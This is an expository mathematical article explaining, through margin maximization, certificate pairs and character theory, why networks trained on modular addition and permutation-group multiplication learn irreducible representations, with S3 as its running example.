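# Maximum-margin explanations of the features networks learn for finite group multiplication

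## Groups, representations and margins

In the group composition task, a neural network learns to multiply elements of a finite group, which is a finite collection of elements with a multiplication rule. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must give its highest score, or logit, to their product ab. The most familiar case is addition modulo a prime, where the group's "multiplication" is addition with wraparound. Another is the group of permutations of a set of objects, where multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. The task suits researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks, because they know every right answer in advance and the mathematics is well understood.

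Researchers repeatedly find that the weights of these networks are made of the group's irreducible representations, or irreps, which are ways of writing the group's elements as matrices that can't be broken into smaller representations. For modular addition, the irreps are waves of a single frequency. The training data doesn't specify irreps, and many other weights would give the same answers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats this as a safety problem because several algorithms fit the data equally well, training ends at one of them, and two networks with the same loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The irreps a network uses also vary with the random seed. These findings raise the questions of why irreps appear at all and why some appear rather than others.

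Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, argue that the learned weights maximize the margin for a given weight size, where the margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) instead studies training, in which gradient flow from random weights drives each neuron onto a single irrep and its complex conjugate.

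Researchers also disagree about what the trained networks compute, which matters because explaining the weights depends on describing them correctly. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the networks multiply the irreps' matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks track which coset, or shifted subgroup, each element belongs to. A later account combines the two descriptions using ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that an irrep's matrices permute.

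### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group G is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element e that leaves every element unchanged, and an inverse for every element. The number of elements is written |G|. The running example is S3, the group of all six permutations of three objects. Its elements are e, the swaps (12), (13) and (23), and the 3-cycles (123) and (132), where (12) swaps objects 1 and 2, and (123) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

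Products are read from right to left, so (13)(12) swaps 1 and 2, then swaps 1 and 3, which gives (123). The opposite order, (12)(13), gives (132). S3 is the smallest group in which the order of multiplication matters.

A subgroup is a subset that is a group in its own right. Take H = {e, (12)}, the permutations that leave object 3 where it is. Multiplying every element of H on the left by a fixed g gives the left coset gH, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg. With g = (13):

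- the left coset is {(13), (123)}, the permutations that send object 3 to place 1;
- the right coset is {(13), (132)}, the permutations that send object 1 to place 3.

Two permutations in S3 are in the same left coset of H exactly when they send object 3 to the same place, and in the same right coset exactly when they send the same object to place 3.

Conjugation by g replaces x with gxg⁻¹, which amounts to relabelling the objects. Elements that conjugation can turn into one another form a conjugacy class. S3 has three: the identity, the three swaps and the two 3-cycles. Conjugation can also turn one subgroup into another. Conjugating H by (13) gives K = {e, (23)}, and the left coset (13)H is the same set as the right coset K(13). The coset account of Stander and colleagues depends on such shared cosets. The subgroup {e, (123), (132)} consists of the even permutations, those that take an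 even number of swaps. Conjugation maps this subgroup to itself, so its left and right cosets coincide.

### Irreps and characters

A representation R assigns to each group element g an invertible d × d matrix R(g) such that R(g)R(h) = R(gh), so multiplying the matrices reproduces the group's multiplication. The number d is the representation's dimension.

S3 has a representation by 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the coordinates of a vector (x, y, z). This representation splits into two smaller ones, because the matrices fix every vector with three equal coordinates and map the plane x + y + z = 0 to itself. An irrep (irreducible representation) is a representation that contains no smaller one. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreps, and in suitable coordinates all its matrices are unitary (orthogonal, if the entries are real).

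S3 has three irreps, up to a change of coordinates. The trivial irrep sends every element to 1. The sign representation sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. The third is the two-dimensional standard representation, which is the action on the plane just described. If the objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 3-cycle rotates the plane by 120 degrees one way or the other, and each swap reflects it.

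The character χ of a representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries, as a function of g. Traces do not change under conjugation, so a character takes one value on each conjugacy class, and a small table holds everything:

| Irrep | d | identity (1 element) | swaps (3) | 3-cycles (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
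| standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each entry in the bottom row is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The trace of a permutation matrix equals that number, and the trivial representation contributes 1 to the trace.

The table is square because a finite group has as many irreps as conjugacy classes. The squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to |G|, which for S3 gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Both statements hold for every finite group when the irreps can have complex entries. Real matrices are enough for the group of all permutations of n objects, including S3, but not for addition modulo a prime, which is one reason that case needs its own treatment.

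The margin argument uses two consequences. One concerns the individual matrix entries. Fix a position in the matrix, say top left, and read off that entry for every g. The result is a list of |G| numbers, in other words a function on the group. An irrep of dimension d supplies d² such functions, so all the irreps together supply |G| of them. These functions are mutually orthogonal, and they form a basis for all functions on the group. For S3, with s = √3/2:

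| Function | e | (123) | (132) | (23) | (12) | (13) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| standard, top left | 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| standard, top right | 0 | −s | s | 0 | s | −s |
| standard, bottom left | 0 | s | −s | 0 | s | −s |
| standard, bottom right | 1 | −½ | −½ | −1 | ½ | ½ |

The entrywise products of any two different rows sum to zero. The squares in a row sum to |G|/d, which is 6 for the one-dimensional irreps and 3 for the standard one. A neuron's weights on the possible values of a are also a list of |G| numbers, so they split uniquely into one part from each irrep. "Sparse in irreps" means nearly all of the list's squared length lies in a few of those parts. For modular addition, this split is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform.

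The other consequence is that the irreps' characters, each multiplied by the irrep's dimension, sum to |G| at the identity and 0 at every other element. In S3 the sums are 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 at the identity, 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 at the transpositions and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 at the 3-cycles. The general result comes from the representation in which each g acts on the group itself by moving h to gh. This representation contains each irrep d times, where d is the irrep's dimension, so its character is the weighted sum above. That character is also the trace of g's |G| × |G| permutation matrix, which counts the elements with gh = h, so it is |G| for the identity and 0 otherwise.

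Substituting abc⁻¹ for g makes the sum |G| when c = ab and 0 for every other c, so logits equal to this sum would solve the task perfectly, with all the wrong answers tied. Dropping the trivial irrep only lowers every logit by 1. But a correct network does not need all the remaining irreps. In S3, the standard character alone is enough, since it gives logits of 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for the wrong ones. The sign character alone is not enough, because it has the same value on every even permutation.

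### The networks, and one that only memorizes

Morwani and colleagues prove their results for the quadratic network, which has one hidden layer, no bias terms, and neurons that square their input. A neuron consists of three weight vectors u, v and w, each with one entry per group element. Given a and b, it adds

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

to the logit of c, and the network's output is the sum over neurons. The useful part of the square is the cross term 2u(a)v(b), which multiplies something about a by something about b.

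Most empirical work instead uses the ReLU network, which replaces the square with max(0, u(a) + v(b)). The version that Stander and colleagues trained also passes each input through its own embedding matrix and combines the results in a linear layer before the ReLU. These added steps are linear, so each neuron still receives a sum u(a) + v(b). However, the optimizer adjusts the factors of u and v rather than u and v themselves, so penalizing the size of the network's weights is not equivalent to penalizing the size of u, v and w.

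A correct quadratic network need not have any representation structure. In an appendix Morwani and colleagues build one that just stores the multiplication table. For each pair of elements (g, h) it has two neurons:

- in the first, u is 1 at g, v is 1 at h and w is ¼ at gh, with zeros everywhere else;
- in the second, u is the same, while v and w have their signs reversed.

Because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, the two neurons together add 1 to the logit of gh when the input is (g, h), and nothing on any other input. Covering all pairs takes 2|G|² neurons, or 72 for S3. The correct answer's logit is then 1, and all other logits are 0.

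When decomposed into irreps, these weights are about as far from sparse as possible, because a list with a single 1 in it has a component in every irrep. By the orthogonality relations, an irrep of dimension d accounts for a share d²/|G| of the list's squared length. For S3 the shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, whichever element carries the 1. The construction would work for any table of answers, including one that came from no group. Correctness alone therefore cannot explain why trained networks contain irreps, and an explanation must include what makes this solution worse than the others.

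### The margin and the L2,3 norm

For an input pair (a, b), the margin is the logit of ab minus the highest logit among the other group elements. The network's margin is the smallest of these values over all pairs, so a positive margin means that every answer is right.

The raw margin means little because both kinds of network are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant λ multiplies every logit by a fixed power of λ. The power is 3 for the quadratic network (two from the square and one from w) and 2 for the one-hidden-layer ReLU network. Doubling a quadratic network's weights therefore multiplies its margin by eight without changing any of its answers. For a fair comparison, the weights must first be scaled to norm 1, and the result depends on the choice of norm.

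Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm. Join u, v and w into one vector for each neuron, take its ordinary length, sum the cubes of these lengths over all neurons, and take the cube root:

‖θ‖₂,₃ = (Σᵢ ‖(uᵢ, vᵢ, wᵢ)‖³)^(1/3).

The exponent 3 matches the network's homogeneity. Suppose we replace a neuron of length 1 with eight copies, each scaled to length ½. Each copy contributes an eighth of the original output, so the function is unchanged. The L2,3 norm is also unchanged, since 8 × (½)³ = 1, but the ordinary L2 norm rises from 1 to √2. The proof of the margin theorem has to combine many equally good neurons in proportions that give every input the same margin, and the matched norm allows this without an increase in the norm. For the ReLU network, which has homogeneity 2, the matched norm is the plain L2 norm, which ordinary weight decay penalizes.

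Under this norm, correct solutions can have different normalized margins. The memorizing network has its smallest norm when u, v and w are equally long within each neuron, which gives a normalized margin of 2/(3√3·|G|²), or about 0.011 for S3. A quadratic network whose logits are the standard character of S3 can reach 1/54, or about 0.019. By the general theorem of Morwani and colleagues, the maximum for S3 is about 0.024, and a network needs both the sign and standard representations to attain it.

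In these theorems, the margin only selects one correct set of weights from many. The theorems define it over the complete multiplication table, and all three of these networks answer every pair correctly. In learning theory, a large margin usually matters because it guarantees good performance on unseen data, but here no pairs are held out.

### Why training might maximize the margin

Ranking solutions by margin helps explain what networks learn only if training tends to end near the top of the ranking. The main support for this comes from *Regularization Matters*, in which Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with a weight penalty equal to a small coefficient λ times some power of the weights' norm. For any homogeneous network that can separate the data, they proved that the normalized margin of the global minimizer approaches the largest possible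 margin as λ goes to zero. They state the theorem for two classes and extend it to many.

The reason is easy to see in outline. When the penalty is weak, the minimizer has large weights, and the worst data point dominates the loss. For weights of norm N, normalized margin γ and homogeneity k, the objective is then roughly

exp(−Nᵏγ) + λNʳ,

where r is the power in the penalty. At equal norm, the penalty is the same for every network and the loss falls exponentially with γ, so when N is large even a small advantage in margin decides the matter. The theorem holds for any norm, and that generality is what allows Morwani and colleagues to put an L2,3 penalty on their quadratic networks and study the L2,3 margin.

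However, the theorem applies to global minimizers, which gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to the minimum loss in polynomial time, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks whose neurons are differentiable and have homogeneity 2. Quadratic neurons have homogeneity 3, and ReLU neurons are not differentiable at zero, so strictly speaking, the result covers neither type of network.

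Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyzed the training process with no penalty on the weights. They assume that the network is homogeneous and that the loss has fallen low enough for every training example to be classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without bound. If the direction of the weights converges, its limit is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem, meaning a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum.

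This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. First-order conditions guarantee a global maximum for linear models, but the margin problem for these networks is not convex, and Lyu and Li remark that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent misses the global maximum. The theorem does not rule out a stationary point with a different selection of irreps from the maximum-margin network. Convergence is also very slow. For a network of homogeneity 3, the norm of the weights grows like the cube root of the logarithm of training time, so doubling the norm raises the required training time to roughly its eighth power. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs.

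The norms also differ. Lyu and Li measure weights with the L2 norm, so for a quadratic network trained without a penalty, their result concerns the L2 margin. The maximizer of that margin may differ from the L2,3 maximizer that Morwani and colleagues characterize. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the L2 norm is the matched one, but Lyu and Li prove their result for ReLU networks only under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and the maximum-margin theorems for groups do not extend to ReLU neurons.

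## How the margin argument works for modular addition

In addition modulo a prime p, the inputs a and b and the answer c are numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the right answer is a + b with wraparound. If we place these numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, addition becomes rotation. For any whole number ζ from 1 to p − 1, the quantity

cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p)

is largest exactly when c = a + b, so a network could solve the task by using this cosine as the logit of c. The number ζ is the frequency, the number of full waves that fit around the circle. Frequencies ζ and p − ζ give the same cosine, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different ones. Each corresponds to a pair of complex irreps of the group.

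Morwani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide quadratic network with the largest possible L2,3 margin consists entirely of such waves. The claim covers all possible settings of the weights, so the proof must rule out networks with a larger margin without checking each one.

### Certificate pairs

Suppose we average the margin over the p² input pairs, using some distribution q, instead of taking its smallest value. An average is never below the minimum, so the best average that any network can reach under q is an upper limit on every network's margin. This is the max-min inequality:

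max over θ of (min over q of the average margin) ≤ min over q of (max over θ of the average margin),

where θ ranges over networks of norm at most 1. On the left, the minimum over q is simply the margin at the worst data point, because q can put all its weight there.

In general there may be a gap between the two sides. A certificate pair is a network θ* and a distribution q* that together show there is none. The network θ* must have the highest average margin under q* of any network, and q* must put weight only on input pairs where the margin of θ* is smallest. Then, for any other network θ,

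margin(θ) ≤ average margin of θ under q* ≤ average margin of θ* under q* = margin(θ*).

The first step holds because a minimum cannot exceed an average. The second holds because θ* has the largest average margin under q*, and the last holds because q* puts weight only on the points where θ* has its smallest margin. So θ* has the largest possible margin.

If another network ties with θ*, both inequalities in the chain must be equalities. That network therefore also has the best average under q*, and its margin is the same at every input pair to which q* gives weight. One certificate pair is thus enough to prove both properties for all maximum-margin networks.

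Morwani and colleagues choose the uniform distribution for q*. Shifting a by s and b by t only shifts the answer by s + t, so this symmetry treats all input pairs alike. They then need to find the networks with the largest average margin.

### Many wrong answers

If there were only two possible answers, the margin would be the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's logit. Both are sums over neurons, so the average margin would also be a sum over neurons, and we could study each neuron alone. With more answers, the margin subtracts the highest wrong logit. Which wrong logit is highest depends on all the neurons together, so we can no longer split the margin into a separate term for each neuron.

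For example, suppose there are two wrong answers. One neuron gives the right answer a logit of 2 and the wrong answers 3 and 0. Another gives the right answer 2 and the wrong answers 0 and 3. Each neuron alone has a margin of −1, but together they give the right answer 4 and each wrong answer 3, for a margin of +1.

The class-weighted margin avoids the problem by replacing the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, using weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, each neuron in the example scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the pair scores the sum, 1.

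An average of wrong logits is at most the highest one, so the class-weighted margin is at least as large as the true margin. A network that maximizes the class-weighted margin could therefore have a poor true margin. To rule this out, Morwani and colleagues require that, at every input pair with nonzero weight under q*, every wrong answer with nonzero weight has the highest wrong logit under θ*. The two margins are then equal for θ*, as they are for the pair of neurons above, whose wrong answers tie at 3. If θ* also has the best average class-weighted margin, no network can have a better average true margin, and the certificate holds.

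For modular addition, the margin argument gives all p − 1 wrong answers equal weight. The condition then requires θ* to give every wrong answer the same logit.

The L2,3 norm completes the reduction to single neurons because its exponent matches the network's homogeneity. The network's average class-weighted margin is therefore at most the score of the best neuron of length 1. A network reaches this limit when every active neuron is a scaled copy of a best neuron and the cubes of the neurons' lengths sum to 1, however that total is divided among them. Under the ordinary L2 norm, the best average would come from putting all the weight into a single neuron, which cannot solve the task.

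### The score of a single neuron

The rest of the problem concerns one neuron, with weights u, v and w. Adding a constant to every entry of w raises all the logits equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so the best w has entries that sum to zero. The average of w over the wrong answers is then −w(a + b)/(p − 1), and the neuron's average class-weighted margin is

p/(p − 1) × the average over a and b of (u(a) + v(b))² w(a + b).

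If we expand the square, the u(a)² term disappears because, for fixed a, a + b runs over all p numbers as b varies, and w averages to zero over them. The v(b)² term disappears for the same reason, leaving only the cross term 2u(a)v(b)w(a + b).

Now take the discrete Fourier transform, û(j) = Σₐ u(a)e^(−2πija/p), and do the same for v and w. When we average the cross term over a and b, every combination of waves cancels unless their frequencies match. The neuron's score becomes

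2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over the nonzero frequencies j.

The weights are real, so the terms for j and p − j are complex conjugates. Their sum is 2|û(j)||v̂(j)||ŵ(j)| times the cosine of θᵤ(j) + θᵥ(j) − θ_w(j), where the θs are the phases, or starting angles, of the three waves. Changing a phase does not change the norm, so this cosine is 1 for the best neuron, which means its output phase equals the sum of its input phases.

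### Why one frequency wins

Each term of the score multiplies three amplitudes, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Let s(j) be the share of the neuron's squared length at frequency j, counting j and p − j together. For given shares, the score is highest when u, v and w have equal amplitudes at each frequency, and it is then

√(2/27)/(√p(p − 1)) × Σ s(j)^(3/2).

If one frequency has all of the neuron's squared norm, the score is 1. If two frequencies have half each, every amplitude is smaller by a factor of √2, so each product of three amplitudes is smaller by a factor of about 2.83, and the two products add up to only 2/2.83, or about 0.71. Even a 90–10 split gives only 0.854 + 0.032, or about 0.89. The neuron concentrates on one frequency because the score is cubic in the amplitudes and the norm limit is quadratic. If the score multiplied only two amplitudes, the shares would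 add up to 1 and splitting would not lower the score.

The memorizing network scores poorly under the same formula because its weights are spread over all frequencies. For p = 71, each neuron scores only 17% of the maximum, and so does the whole network.

### Combining the neurons

A single-frequency neuron is the best possible neuron, but a network in which all neurons share one frequency can have a very small margin. Its logits are proportional to cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p), so some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For p = 71, its margin is only about 0.4% of the maximum, well below the memorizing network's. Combining frequencies fixes this, as the case p = 5 shows:

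| Contribution to the logit of c | c = a + b | c = a + b ± 1 | c = a + b ± 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| frequency 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| frequency 2 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| sum | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Neither frequency ties the wrong answers by itself, but the sum does. For any odd prime p, adding the cosines of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. (Morwani and colleagues print 0 for the wrong answers, but the proof needs only the tie.)

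Quadratic neurons can produce these cosines exactly. Trigonometric identities split the cosine of a + b − c into four products, each with one factor that depends on a, one on b and one on c. Two neurons make each product, using the same difference of squares as the memorizing network. This takes eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) in total, and they all satisfy the phase rule. The network θ* consists of these neurons with equal lengths, scaled so that the network has norm 1. Every input pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie, which completes the certificate.

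### The theorem

For a one-hidden-layer quadratic network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest L2,3 margin on the full addition table is

γ* = √(2/27)/(√p(p − 1)).

For p = 5, the required width is 16 and the margin is about 0.030. For p = 71, they are 280 and about 0.00046. In any network that reaches this margin, each active neuron has the form

- u(a) = λ cos(θᵤ + 2πζa/p),
- v(b) = λ cos(θᵥ + 2πζb/p),
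- w(c) = λ cos(θ_w + 2πζc/p),

with one frequency ζ and one scale λ for all three vectors, and with θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

This last clause follows from the restriction on networks that tie with θ*, not from the analysis of single neurons, where all frequencies score equally well. Every input pair must have margin exactly γ*, and all wrong answers for a given pair must have equal logits. The logit of c must therefore be a function of a and b alone, plus γ* when c = a + b. As a function of c, that extra term contains every nonzero frequency in equal strength.

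A neuron of frequency ζ can supply only the frequency-ζ part of the spike. Its cross term contains no other frequency, and its squared terms each depend on c and only one of the inputs, so they cannot produce a component that varies with a, b and c together. Other neurons therefore cannot make up for a missing frequency. The calculation also shows that the cubes of the neurons' lengths must have the same total at each frequency, because the spike contains all frequencies equally. This is a stronger result than the theorem states.

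The width of 4(p − 1) comes from the construction of θ*, and a smaller width might be enough. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. Their version uses neurons that raise their input to the kth power, and a norm with exponent k + 1. It requires a width of 2^(2k−2)(p − 1), which reduces to 4(p − 1) for two inputs, and they note that this may not be the smallest possible. They also trained a network of 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, using half of all possible sums. Although the theorem assumes all possible sums, the neurons still came to use almost entirely one frequency each and spread nearly evenly over the frequencies.

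### Trained networks

Morwani and colleagues tested the two-input theorem with p = 71 and 500 neurons. They trained on the full table by gradient descent for 40,000 steps, with a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁴. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the loss falls, they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2. They then measured what fraction of the Fourier power of each neuron's input weights was at its strongest frequency.

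For quadratic networks trained with an L2,3 penalty, this share varied between neurons at initialization and was almost exactly 1 for every neuron after training. The normalized margin also approached the predicted maximum. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), a blog post about the work, shows the same for p = 23. These results matter because the theory linking training to the margin concerns global minimizers, and ordinary gradient descent came close to one here. But the penalty used the same norm as the theorem, so the experiment does not show that networks trained in more common ways maximize this margin.

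For ReLU networks with an L2 penalty, the share ended up around 0.9. Edelman and colleagues describe the weights as periodic but not smooth, and suspect the ReLU is the reason. In both kinds of network, the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 neurons per frequency. For the quadratic network, the equal totals of cubed lengths explain this even spread if the neurons have similar lengths. The theorem does not explain it for the ReLU network.

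Later work gives some support to the suspicion about the ReLU. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the early training gradient for a ReLU neuron whose weights are pure cosines, in the limit of large p. The gradient also contains multiples of the neuron's frequency, with strengths that fall roughly as the inverse square of the multiple. Training therefore pushes the weights slightly away from a pure wave. This effect can be small. When He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23 with AdamW, a standard optimizer, cosines fitted the weights almost perfectly, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Their network uses the same weights for both inputs, so the phase rule predicts an output phase of twice the input phase, which they also found.

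Pure cosines would also work in a ReLU network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with the theorem's cosine form and random input phases give the right answer with probability tending to 1 as the width grows. The proof allows any choice of nonzero frequencies, so it does not explain why trained networks use all of them. It also does not address the margin.

Noisy training data provides a harder test. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong answers. They then filtered each neuron, keeping only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, and its waves approximately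 obeyed the phase rule. When they replaced the ReLU with a square after training, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved. The ReLU networks had apparently learned something close to the quadratic solution, with the memorized errors mostly in the other frequencies.

However, training does not force every ReLU neuron onto a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, for any prime p of at least 5. From some starting weights, which random initialization produces with positive probability, the neuron switches off permanently with its Fourier power spread over several frequencies. From others, it stays active but memorizes a single entry of the table. The margin theorem applies to neither case, because one neuron cannot solve the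 task and so has no positive margin to maximize.

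## The margin theorem for groups with real representations

Morwani and colleagues extend the argument to groups in which the order of multiplication matters. The certificate pair, the class-weighted margin and the L2,3 norm work as before. However, a neuron's amplitude at one frequency becomes a d × d matrix of coefficients for one irrep, so proving the theorem also requires finding the best matrix. The irreps can also differ in dimension, and they no longer score equally well when the wrong answers are weighted equally.

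The theorem covers groups whose irreps all have real matrix forms, including the permutation groups and the symmetry groups of regular polygons. It does not cover addition modulo an odd prime, whose nontrivial irreps are complex waves. It also excludes the group of eight quaternion units ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, which has a two-dimensional irrep with a real character that no real 2 × 2 matrices reproduce. An irrep with character χ can be tested by averaging χ(g²) over the group. The average is 1 if the irrep has a real matrix form, 0 if its character is complex, and −1 if its character is real but it has no real matrix form. For example, squaring the six elements of S3 gives the identity four times and a 3-cycle twice. The standard representation has character 2 at the identity and −1 at a 3-cycle, so the average is (4 × 2 − 2)/6 = 1.

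### From weight vectors to matrices

The entries of the irreps' matrices form a basis for all functions on the group, so we can write a neuron's first weight vector as

u(a) = Σ α(i, j) R(a)ᵢⱼ, summed over all irreps R and all positions (i, j).

For each irrep, the coefficients α(i, j) of u form a d × d matrix α, and those of v and w form matrices β and γ. Since the squares of each matrix entry of an irrep sum to |G|/d over the group, the squared length of u is the sum over irreps of (|G|/d)‖α‖², where ‖α‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients.

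Any wrong answer to the input (a, b) has the form c = abg for some g other than the identity. As in modular addition, we can remove the constant part of w without changing the margin. The squared terms then average to zero, leaving 2u(a)v(b)w(abg).

Consider the part of w that comes from one irrep R. Because R(abg) = R(a)R(b)R(g), each of its entries is a sum of products of one entry from each of the three matrices. When we average over a, we are multiplying u(a) by entries of R(a), and orthogonality removes every part of u that comes from a different irrep. The average over b does the same to v. An irrep in w therefore interacts only with the same irrep in u and v, and all cross terms between different irreps vanish. Each of the two averages leaves a factor of 1/d, so

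average of u(a)v(b)w(abg) = Σ tr(αβR(g)γᵀ)/d², summed over the irreps.

For the right answer, g is the identity and each term is tr(αβγᵀ)/d². This trace replaces the product of three amplitudes in modular addition.

The wrong answers simplify if we give the same weight τ to every g in a conjugacy class C. The average of R(g) over a class commutes with every matrix of the irrep, which forces it to be a multiple of the identity matrix, and its trace shows that the multiple is χ(C)/d. In the standard representation of S3, for example, the two 120-degree rotations average to −½ times the identity matrix, and the three reflections average to zero. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is then

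2 × Σ m · tr(αβγᵀ)/d², with m = 1 − Σ τ(C)|C|χ(C)/d.

The first sum is over the non-trivial irreps and the second is over the classes other than the identity, where |C| is the number of elements in C. The factor m measures how well an irrep separates the right answer from the weighted average of the wrong ones.

### The best neuron for one irrep

If a neuron uses only one irrep, its score depends on tr(αβγᵀ). Two applications of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

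tr(αβγᵀ) ≤ ‖αβ‖‖γ‖ ≤ ‖α‖‖β‖‖γ‖,

and for a neuron of fixed length, the product on the right is largest when the three norms are equal. The best score for a neuron of length 1 is therefore

2/(3√3·|G|^(3/2)) × m/√d.

The published theorem concludes only that each neuron uses a single irrep, but the inequalities determine much more. The first is an equality only if γ is a positive multiple of αβ. For the second, note that each entry of αβ is the dot product of a row of α and a column of β. Equality requires every nonzero row of α to be parallel to every nonzero column of β, so they all lie along one direction y. This means that α = xyᵀ, β = yzᵀ and γ = xzᵀ for three vectors x, y and z of equal length, and the neuron's weights are

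- u(a) = x·R(a)y,
- v(b) = y·R(b)z,
- w(c) = x·R(c)z.

This is called a rank-one neuron because each of its coefficient matrices has rank one. For an irrep of dimension 6, the three matrices have 108 entries in total, but x, y and z have only 18. Because the weights share these vectors, u and v determine w, as the phase rule ensures in modular addition.

Other neurons can use a single irrep without reaching the best score. For example, if u, v and w are all copies of the character χ, then α, β and γ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the neuron reaches only 1/√d of the best score, or 71% for the standard representation of S3.

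*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* derives the same form by analyzing training, without using the margin. It fixes the lengths of u, v and w and follows gradient flow on an approximate loss that is accurate while the logits are small. With probability 1, each neuron's coefficient matrices become rank-one, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the input matrices. Rank-one neurons in a trained network therefore would not show which of the two explanations is correct.

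A neuron could also divide its weights among several irreps but, as with frequencies, any split scores lower than the best single irrep. The remaining step is to find which irreps have the largest m/√d, which depends on the weights τ.

### Why equal weights fail

For modular addition, all wrong answers had equal weight. If we do the same here, τ = 1/(|G| − 1). A non-trivial character sums to zero over the group, so it sums to −d over the elements other than the identity. Therefore m is |G|/(|G| − 1) for every non-trivial irrep, and the neuron scores differ only by the factor 1/√d, which is largest for the one-dimensional irreps.

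In a permutation group, the only non-trivial one-dimensional irrep is the sign representation. The networks with the best average would therefore consist entirely of sign neurons, which cannot solve the task by themselves. For S3, equal weights give an upper bound of 0.0314 on the margin, but no network reaches it, so equal weights cannot give a certificate.

Equal weights do describe the start of training. While all logits are near zero, the softmax gives every answer about the same probability, and the cross-entropy loss compares the right logit with the plain average. Early training might therefore favor low-dimensional irreps. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a bias of this kind for networks that multiply a sequence of elements. This bias is subtle for two elements and grows with sequence length. The maximum margin depends instead on the highest wrong logits, which matter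 most late in training.

### Weights that put the irreps level

For the certificate, we need weights that make m/√d the same for every non-trivial irrep. Define a function t on the group that equals 1 at the identity and −τ(C) on every other class C. It is constant on classes, so it is a combination of characters. By orthogonality, the coefficient of χ in this combination is dm/|G|. To put the irreps level, m must be proportional to √d, so the coefficient must be proportional to d^1.5. The trivial character has coefficient zero because the weights add up to 1 and t therefore sums to zero. Finally, t must equal 1 at the identity, which fixes the overall scale:

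τ(C) = −Σ d^1.5 χ(C) / Σ d^2.5.

Both sums run over the non-trivial irreps, as do all the sums over irreps below. With these weights, m/√d equals |G|/Σd^2.5 for every irrep.

The solution is useful only if no weight is negative. Otherwise, the weighted sum of wrong logits would no longer be an average and could exceed the highest of them, and the class-weighted margin would no longer bound the true margin from above. The theorem therefore has a character condition:

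Σ d^1.5 χ(C) < 0 for every class C other than the identity.

If the exponent were 1, the condition would hold for every group, because Σ dχ(C) over the nontrivial irreps is always −1. The exponent 1.5 gives the larger irreps more influence, and if their characters are positive on some class, the sum can be positive. The condition holds for permutations of up to five objects but fails for some other groups.

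The strict inequality also gives every wrong answer a positive weight, so the certificate restricts all the wrong logits of a maximum-margin network.

### The theorem

The last step is to build a network θ* from these best neurons in which all wrong answers tie. The character of an irrep at abc⁻¹ is

χ(abc⁻¹) = Σ R(a)ᵢⱼ R(b)ⱼₖ R(c)ᵢₖ, summed over i, j and k,

because R(c⁻¹) is the transpose of R(c) when the matrices are orthogonal. This is a sum of d³ products, each with one factor for a, one for b and one for c. Two quadratic neurons make each product by the same difference of squares as in the memorizing network. All of them are rank-one neurons, with coordinate vectors for x, y and z.

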